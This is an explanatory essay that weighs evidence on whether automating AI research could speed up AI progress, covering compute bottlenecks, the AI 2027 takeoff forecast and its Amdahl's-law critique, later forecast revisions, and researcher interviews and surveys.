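More efficient algorithms don't let a developer run more tests if the tests have to keep up with the frontier. Suppose a frontier model takes 100 units of compute to train and a useful test takes 1% of that. After algorithms become twice as efficient, the developer uses the same 100 units to train a better model. A test at 1% of that model's scale still takes one unit, so the developer can run more AI researchers but no more tests.

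Davidson doubts that near-frontier tests are essential. He argues that over ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these tests, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But the world total is a poor measure of what the leading developers could do. A company that spends 100 times as much on both training and experiments can run as many near-frontier tests as before, even if everyone else falls behind. The growing number of researchers may also have made up for fewer tests.

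### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data consist of 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each for one firm in one year. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a firm that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. The estimate is the slope σ in

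ln(research compute / employees) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This σ is the elasticity of substitution. Fixed compute imposes a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

Using total research compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. They then replaced total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run, defined as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

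The answer depends on whether the analysis uses the price of compute or the price of an experiment. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Meanwhile, the firms bought so much more compute that wages fell as a share of their spending. When a firm spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting cheaper, the usual explanation is that it is replacing other inputs with it. If the price is rising instead, the growing share suggests that the firm cannot do without it.

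A software explosion is at least possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires progress to accelerate even with a constant human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two results. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate of 90% for experiments at OpenAI that year suggests a very different ratio, though it may be based on a broader definition of experiments.

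Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would not change either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. Assuming a fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the near-frontier estimate, because the number of near-frontier experiments then never changes in the data and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Once training compute cancels, σ depends only on how the number of employees moved with relative prices among firms with similar training compute, which is weak evidence of how experiments and labour combine. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

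The higher estimate is also questionable, because adding training compute to the equation changed σ, which should not have happened if total compute were the right input. Both researchers also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### How labour can save compute

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 tests a year. Bugs ruin a fifth of them, and one in 50 of the rest leads to an improvement, which gives 16 improvements a year. If careful checking removes the bugs, the total rises to 20. If better judgment also raises the success rate to one in ten, the total rises to 100. If researchers can also learn as much from tests that use a tenth of the compute, they can run 10,000 tests and find 1,000 improvements. That is more than 60 times as many as at the start, with no extra compute.

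In some settings, AI systems already predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work, according to Chan and colleagues. But the gain from a higher success rate is limited, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model. In this example, the limit is fiftyfold.

Smaller tests have no such obvious limit, and researchers already use "scaling laws" to predict the performance of large models from small ones. But small tests can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 each year at the frontier, but only 1.5 in small models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have underestimated it.

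In an extreme version of this pattern, an algorithmic improvement helps only if the developer also trains larger models. Capabilities would then eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing, no matter how many ideas researchers produced. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation, which is that developers looked for algorithms that would work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

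Research can also run short of good ideas, even when tests are cheap. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly, which suggests that the agents ran short of ideas while further improvements were still possible.

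### Dividing research among many AIs

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that even with enough compute, AI researchers might still have to wait for one another. Two teams that independently discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

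In the standard models, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, but enough of them could still produce any rate of progress. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, for example, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the available research inputs, and the amount of them that people or AIs can use in parallel with current tools. These tools include software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

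Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Adding chips allows more calculations to run at once, but completing a sequence of dependent calculations sooner requires a technical advance such as faster chips. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needed a new run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year, however many researchers worked on them. Developers could avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach the same capability sooner. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either method can go.

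The other difficulty is coordinating the thinking of many AI researchers. Unlike people, new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and share code and results immediately, and Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

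The outcome depends on how fast the tools for parallel work improve. If they keep up with the growth of research inputs, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell does not know which case applies and says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, to find out when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

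### Estimates from 2026

Even without a ceiling, fixed compute can prevent an explosion. Analysts often summarise the feedback loop with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stays in this range and nothing else interferes, they calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

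That calculation leaves out compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another model of the feedback loop, also omits limits on experiment compute, though it notes that compute could be a strong complement to labour. When ρ is 0 and compute is fixed, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion amounts to multiplying r by labour's weight, 1 − α. With equal weights, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.6 to 0.95, which is entirely below 1, so the acceleration would fade. The reduction is unnecessary if r already measures the returns to labour alone, as Chan and colleagues intend. But they acknowledge that the estimates come from years when compute grew rapidly, which probably makes r look too high.

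Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey about a different model, productivity rose by about 9% per point.

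Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the productivity of staff, who are one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third and ρ is 0, quadrupling staff productivity raises total research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point. Current models would then be well below the threshold, although the gain per point is probably rising.

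A better estimate of ρ would require developers to vary labour and compute separately. The most reliable method that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But to tell a ceiling of 2 from no ceiling, managers would have to distinguish a gain of 33% from one of 41%. Experiments with AI labour are more promising, because a developer can increase it a hundredfold for one team without hiring anyone.

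## The dispute over forecasts of faster AI research

Forecasts of the feedback loop between AI and AI research depend on estimates of how much faster research becomes at each level of AI ability. One of the best-known sets of estimates comes from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Critics objected that this pace ignores Amdahl's law.

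### From abilities to a multiplier

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) express the effect of AI as a progress multiplier. If a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute, so the multiplier excludes gains from larger training runs. They attribute about half of current AI progress to those gains, so a large multiplier speeds up overall AI progress by only about half as much.

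The forecast has four milestones. At the first three, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, using 5% of its compute, and each agent must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Median time for humans alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best coders at the coding involved in AI research | 5 | 4 years |
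| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best researchers at their whole job | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. The four years in the first row apply only if it is not.

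The forecast converts human-only times to calendar time by dividing them by a multiplier that rises steadily from one milestone to the next. As the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, it averages about 64, so 19 years of human work take less than four months. This method fits well over a century of human work into about a year. The forecast is very uncertain, with an 80% interval for superintelligence from June 2027 to after 2100.

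### Where the multipliers come from

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster. They accept that research as a whole speeds up far less, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. They then guess how abundant coding labour could help with those steps:

- The company could give its most important team all the chips for a while, since the team would no longer leave them idle while it writes code (1.5 to 3 times faster).
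- Teams could find ways to use smaller experiments (1.2 to 2).
- They could catch bugs in advance and stop failing runs early (1.2 to 2).
- They could design experiments that test more at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Identical AI coders would share blind spots, which could slow research slightly (0.8 to 1).

These factors multiply to 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call a guess.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways. The first, multiplying a longer list of factors, gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The second began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per unit of work,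 and so progresses about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Adjustments for more researchers, better researchers and shared blind spots raised this to 26. The third method started with answers to a similar question from five current or former employees of AI companies, and gave 24 after adjustments.

The multiplier of 250 comes from a survey of eight acquaintances who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10. The final increase to 2,000 is a rough guess at a further factor of 8.

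The multiplier of 5 comes from multiplying separate guesses, the weakest of these methods. That method gave 417 where the other two gave about 25. Similarly, the five employees' estimates for separate factors multiplied to about 14, while their direct answers averaged about 5. Reducing the superhuman coder's 5.8 by the same ratio would give about 2. The two highest multipliers are weak for a different reason, because they extrapolate from eight people's opinions about human researchers to systems far outside the human range.

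### The objection and the definitions

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises the forecast's thoroughness but disputes the speedup it predicts. Its author argues that AI research involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also collect and clean data, build tests, manage training runs and evaluate safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. In one example, research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helps with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow and research can become at most 100 times faster, which would rule out the multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

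Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones exclude this case by definition. A superhuman AI researcher must do the whole job of the best human researchers, including the parts that would otherwise slow it down. Even if it is no better than a person at the ten stubborn activities, it does them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit on the overall speedup from 100 times to 3,000 times. He compared this to pure mathematics, assuming that it needs no compute. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast, however varied the work is. In his view, any remaining limit on AI research must come from something other than labour, chiefly compute.

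The essayist largely accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrawing the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research once AI reached each milestone. But they added that broader definitions might make the milestones take longer to reach.

If a company's AI is superb at 190 of the 200 activities and poor at ten, the company by definition doesn't yet have a superhuman AI researcher, and Amdahl's law applies to it in full. The definition doesn't determine whether that stage lasts a month or ten years.

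The definitions also leave gaps. Lifland said they cover everything researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research abilities, but that he would treat data collection separately. If better models need data that only people can supply, collecting it could still slow progress. He and Kokotajlo expect AI-generated data to ease this problem. A superhuman coder, as defined, also only has to automate coding, so Amdahl's law still applies to the first multiplier.

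### What a multiplier of 5 requires

Suppose coding takes 40 weeks of a 100-week project and becomes instant. The project then takes 60 weeks, so the overall speedup, S, is at most 1.67. For a speedup of 5, the project would have to take 20 weeks, so everything other than coding would have to become three times as fast.

If some of the remaining steps don't speed up, the others have to speed up more. Suppose that 45 of the 60 weeks are experiments and 15 are discussion and planning. If AI coders cannot shorten the planning, cutting the total to 20 weeks requires experiments to shrink from 45 weeks to five, a ninefold speedup. Fewer rounds of research would shorten both. With half as many rounds, planning takes 7.5 weeks and experiments 22.5, so experiments need to become only 1.8 times as fast to reach the same total.

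The multiplier measures progress, so it also rises when projects become more valuable. Research would also be five times as fast if projects took 60 weeks and each produced three times as much improvement. The same would be true if the other steps became 1.73 times as fast and each project produced 1.73 times as much improvement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guesses come close to this. The direct gain of 1.67 falls within their range of 1.5 to 3 for the first item on their list. The middle values of their ranges for the other four items multiply to about 2.8, for a total of 4.6. A multiplier near 5 is possible, but only if several savings all happen and apply to planning as well as experiments. A multiplier of 25 would require everything except coding to become 15 times as fast, which is hard to imagine without automating most of it.

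### Ways around the slow steps

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer Amdahl's law mainly by arguing that AI could choose better experiments. Even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, an AI that picks much more valuable experiments can more than double the pace of progress. This is correct, and avoiding failed projects has the same effect in the earlier examples.

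The essayist replied that overall progress can't be found by just multiplying experiment speed by experiment quality, and that AI would probably become good at choosing experiments long after it became good at coding. Some later evidence goes against the second point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI 2027 forecasters, cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. However, the tasks had verifiable answers, and the essayist's main doubt is about work that is hard to check.

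Greenblatt guesses that the best employee at an AI company is ten times better at using compute than the median employee. If so, an AI that surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would be 100 times better than that employee. Better choices of experiments alone run into a limit, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tests, so a gain this large would also require experiments that use much less compute or yield much more information.

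Another commenter asked whether the argument could be reversed, since human research may be slow because people are especially bad at some crucial step that AI might do very well. If that step takes 90 of a project's 100 weeks, and AI does it 100 times as fast but everything else at half human speed, the project would take 20.9 weeks, a speedup of 4.8. The essayist answered that Amdahl's law is not symmetric, because a chain cannot be as strong as its strongest link. But the example is consistent with Amdahl's law, since the accelerated step accounts for 90% of the original time. The example would matter for AI research only if one step took up most of the time and AI turned out to be good at it.

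In a further reply, a commenter on the follow-up essay imagines a company with OpenAI's compute but only 300 mediocre researchers, who work 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argues that this company would surely make much slower progress, so much faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. When labour and compute are complements, however, cutting labour slows research more than adding labour speeds it up. With equal weights on labour and compute and ρ = −1, extra labour can at most double the pace, but a hundredfold cut in labour makes research about 50 times slower. The commenter doubts that the asymmetry is this strong, which again depends on the value of ρ.

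Another argument is that researchers have historically kept finding ways past supposed limits. One commenter suggested that a forecast based on the pace of evolution would have given aeroplanes millions of years to develop, but people used faster methods. AI could likewise favour ideas that it can test quickly on small models. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo describes the past decade of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He still considers limits plausible in two areas, learning continually after training and learning from little data.

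The essayist agrees that recent progress is a reason not to assume delays, but suspects that each advance also reveals more of the remaining work, and points to the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its practical usefulness. Past progress is good evidence that a given obstacle will eventually be overcome, but weaker evidence for the takeoff forecast. Researchers overcame past limits over years in which compute grew enormously, whereas in the forecast AI overcomes the next ones within months and without any growth in training compute.

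### The factual disagreements that remain

With the definitions settled, the two sides still disagree about how evenly AI's abilities will improve. Lifland expects coding and messier skills to mature at roughly the same time. A coding task that takes a person months has few intermediate results that machines can easily check, so an AI that can learn to do it has probably also acquired general judgment. The essayist expects slower progress on messy tasks and doubts that very high multipliers are possible when supplies of compute, human data and human experts are nearly fixed.

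A full list of the activities that go into building a new model, with the time each takes, would help settle this, but the essayist could not find one. Lifland had spent time on such a list and thought it less useful than reasoning at a higher level. But without one, nobody can calculate what share of the work is accelerated.

Greenblatt takes an intermediate position. He thinks the multipliers in AI 2027 are too high and the human-only times are somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel, because calendar time is the human-only time divided by the multiplier. On balance, he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 does, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

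### How the forecasters changed their models

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder was early 2028, according to *Comments on AI 2027*, and Lifland's was 2030. In December 2025 they published a new model with Brendan Halstead. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

Much of this five-year delay came from correcting the kind of optimism the essayist had criticised. About two years came from lowering the estimated speedup from AI systems that are not yet superhuman coders. The old model's interpolation had set these early speedups too high, partly because of a bug, and the model had not properly allowed for research getting harder as it advances. Another year came from including experiment compute, which the old model had left out. The rest came from slower expected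 growth in compute and staff and from revised estimates of other parameters.

The later acceleration is also less likely in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, although doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

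METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model as too complex, since it has 33 parameters and METR's has eight. Changing one assumption, whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, could move the date for automating coding from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasters then moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

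In August 2026 the forecasters began to base their dates mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He treated an uplift of 20 as the threshold for the Automated Coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Coding uplift is much closer than benchmark scores to the quantity in dispute, but estimates of it still rely heavily on employees' opinions.

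The August update also made very fast takeoffs less likely by including the time needed to train each new model. Halstead went further and added a 25% chance that unknown sequential bottlenecks would stretch the takeoff to at least six months.

### The early predictions so far

AI 2027 predicted that the progress multiplier would reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress overall was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that the multiplier was well below its forecast. The forecasters' estimate of the multiplier for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year. They explained that they had set the starting value too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

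The essayist called the multiplier the most important part of the forecast and noted that it had scored only 17%. In the comments on Second Thoughts, the essayist's blog, Kokotajlo replied that the low score was mainly due to the corrected starting value, and that the multiplier had since grown at roughly the expected rate. That is a reasonable defence of the predicted trend, but the growth is weak confirmation because the starting and later values are both the forecasters' own guesses.

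By August, the forecasters judged that events were moving at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace. Their update cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI makes AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. If labour has a weight of one third to one half and ρ is 0, that implies a progress multiplier of only 1.2 to 1.3. For a multiplier of 1.9, labour would have to be 3.6 times as productive, even with a weight of one half. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which would exceed that, but the forecasters treat it as a figure for coding alone.

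## Interviews and expert estimates

Several groups have asked researchers how they spend their time, which parts of their work AI could speed up and what would still slow the work down. The answers give rough estimates of the share of work that AI could speed up and how much faster those steps would become, both of which are hard to observe from outside a laboratory.

### AI researchers in 2024

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. The work they described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They thought AI would most easily take over writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs. They expected it to have the most trouble choosing research directions and interpreting results. It was unclear how well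 AI would do at planning experiments in detail, making code efficient and organising training across many chips.

The easier tasks also take the most time. All eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, whereas planning and creating hypotheses took little dedicated time, although six called them extremely important. Automating the easier tasks would therefore speed up a large share of the work, but people would still make the choices that determine whether a project is worth running.

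Owen asked what would change within five years. Two participants expected AI agents to write code and carry out experiments from a researcher's plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their current work. If the automated work took up half of a project's elapsed time, automating it could at most double the project's speed. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

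Four participants pointed out that if AI's work is unreliable, checking it could use up the time saved. Two thought that researchers need to know the details of their code to make sense of the results. Three suspected that companies would rather use scarce compute for experiments than for AI agents.

The optimists' prediction about coding came true in about two years instead of five. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. The 20–50% bound could still hold, because it was about productivity, and Owen warned that the share of working hours AI automates could be a poor guide to how much faster projects finish.

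### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have that person's skills and think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

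The researchers estimated how much faster they would have finished one of their past projects, and how long the company would take to make several years of normal progress. The table shows their answers converted to speedups.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 2–2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 over 5 years' worth |
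| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' worth, 2.5–3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years' worth, 5–10 over 10 |

The highest overall estimate, a speedup of 20, is much smaller than a 900-fold increase in labour. But the range of estimates covers most positions in the dispute about compute. In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a speedup of 2 if ρ is −1 and 20 if ρ is about −0.07.

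Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so extra labour would not help enormously. Another pointed to fields such as robotics, where data from the physical world arrive slowly however many researchers there are. The copies might also create work for each other, such as code review.

The interviewees disagreed most about how much more a company could learn from the same compute. Researcher 1 thought eliminating bugs would speed up experiments by 30% and better design would add 15%. Researcher 3 put these gains at 2–5 times and 2–4 times, respectively. One interviewee argued that competent researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing them better could help a lot. Small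 experiments would gain most, because writing their code often takes longer than running it. But one researcher noted that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

The estimates for separate gains do not always match the overall estimates. Researcher 3 gave four gains that multiply to at least 400, but expected overall progress to be 20 times as fast. The gains presumably overlap, since a well-designed experiment leaves fewer mistakes to remove. Researcher 5's four gains multiply to about 1.5, but the overall estimate was at least 3. These figures are compatible if experiments took half the time and everything else became almost instant, but the interviewers did not ask how the time was divided.

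Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. In the scenario, AI also has exactly the skills of the people it replaces. One interviewee considered this highly unlikely, expecting real systems to be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### Companies and universities

In a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more difficulty with the ideas. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas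 but would struggle to recognise the good ones. These counts show which obstacles researchers think of, but not how much each would slow research down.

Most participants at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher explained that colleagues had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. More sceptical participants said that companies have investors to impress, and several noted that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies. Even with more interviews, the average answer would still depend on how many participants came from each group.

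### Forecasts that can be checked

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) how likely it was that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

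The forecasters then assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts may already have expected such systems, or thought that other steps would still hold research back. They considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR treats the results as only suggestive because some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

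AI abilities have recently improved faster than many experts expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although this meant solving only five of 15 problems. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours when the survey closed in May.

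This rapid progress is a reason to doubt experts who expect AI to remain poor at a given task for many years. It is much weaker evidence that experts underestimate the overall speedup, which also depends on the steps AI does not shorten.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of the process in mind:

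- **Explosion:** AI automates a growing share of the work, and faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle:** AI automates a growing share of the work, but the resulting discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** Some activities, such as inventing new research programmes, stay with people and limit the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

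All four fit the same early data. If AI makes 30% of the work ten times faster, research becomes 1.37 times as fast in each case. They differ in what happens to the other 70% and, in the last case, in whether new work is added to it.

Each side can also explain away evidence against it. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and predict a sudden improvement once developers fix it. When AI automates more tasks, a sceptic can reply that these were the easiest to specify and check, and that progress will stop when such tasks run out.

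The participants still wanted more data, including how companies divide research spending between staff, compute and AI agents. If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work, for example, that would support the expanding-pie model. But the most informative evidence may come late. AI has to master research strategy before it can automate everything, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little sign of that mastery until shortly before full automation.

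### The limits in biomedical research

Biology has a more detailed set of estimates. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a biomedical project into nine tasks:

1. Reviewing existing knowledge
2. Generating ideas and hypotheses
3. Designing experiments
4. Obtaining ethics approval and permits
5. Carrying out experiments
6. Analysing data
7. Interpreting results
8. Preparing the manuscript
9. Getting it published

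Only the fifth is physical. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that future AI could make cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster.

Hebenstreit and colleagues searched for studies that reported how much AI or automation had sped up a research task, and found 20 speedups in 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very high (above 50-fold for cognitive tasks and above 10-fold for physical ones). They used the lower group to estimate a twofold speedup from current AI. For future AI, they chose 100-fold and 25-fold from the upper group as deliberately cautious values.

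The speedups for cognitive tasks mostly come from comparing a machine's running time with a typical human time from another source. An AI agent took five minutes to find which genes were more active in one set of samples than in another. Two laboratory facilities reported 10–12 hours for the same kind of analysis, which gives a speedup of 120 to 140, excluding the time a person would need to check the result. For physical tasks, a robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speedup of 1.7. The chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once achieved a speedup of about 40, much of it a gain in throughput.

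The figures of 100 and 25 therefore come from favourable cases and are extended to every task of the same kind. They are not physical limits, and future systems could exceed them on some tasks and fall far short on others.

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight researchers who had led studies in leading journals whether such speedups would have been plausible in their own projects. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the figure was too high, as did seven of eight for carrying out experiments and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. They were more open to large speedups in paperwork, with four of seven finding a hundredfold speedup plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for manuscripts and three of eight for publication. The researchers had seen the published speedups before answering, which may have made them judge large speedups more plausible.

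All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Most considered the need for people to set research strategy a minor or insignificant limit.

### Combining the two limits

The eight researchers' projects took 72 months on average, of which 52 were cognitive work and 20 were physical. With the two speedups, Amdahl's law gives

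S = 72 / (52/100 + 20/25) = 72 / 1.32 ≈ 55

Physical work takes up 28% of the original project but 61% of the accelerated one.

This calculation assumes all physical work can be sped up, but cells and animals take time to grow. In the hypothetical 36-month project, a quarter of the physical time was spent waiting for biological processes. The table applies the same proportion to the 72-month project, with times in months.

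| Scenario | Cognitive work | Other physical work | Biological waiting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 52 | 15 | 5 | 72 | 1 |
| Only cognitive work speeds up | 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| Only physical work speeds up | 52 | 0.6 | 5 | 57.6 | 1.25 |
| Both speed up | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 6.1 | 12 |

Speeding up cognitive work helps much more at first because there is so much of it. Once both kinds of work speed up, biological waiting takes up most of the remaining time, as it did in the 36-month project. Doubling both speedups, to 200 and 50, would then save only about half a month.

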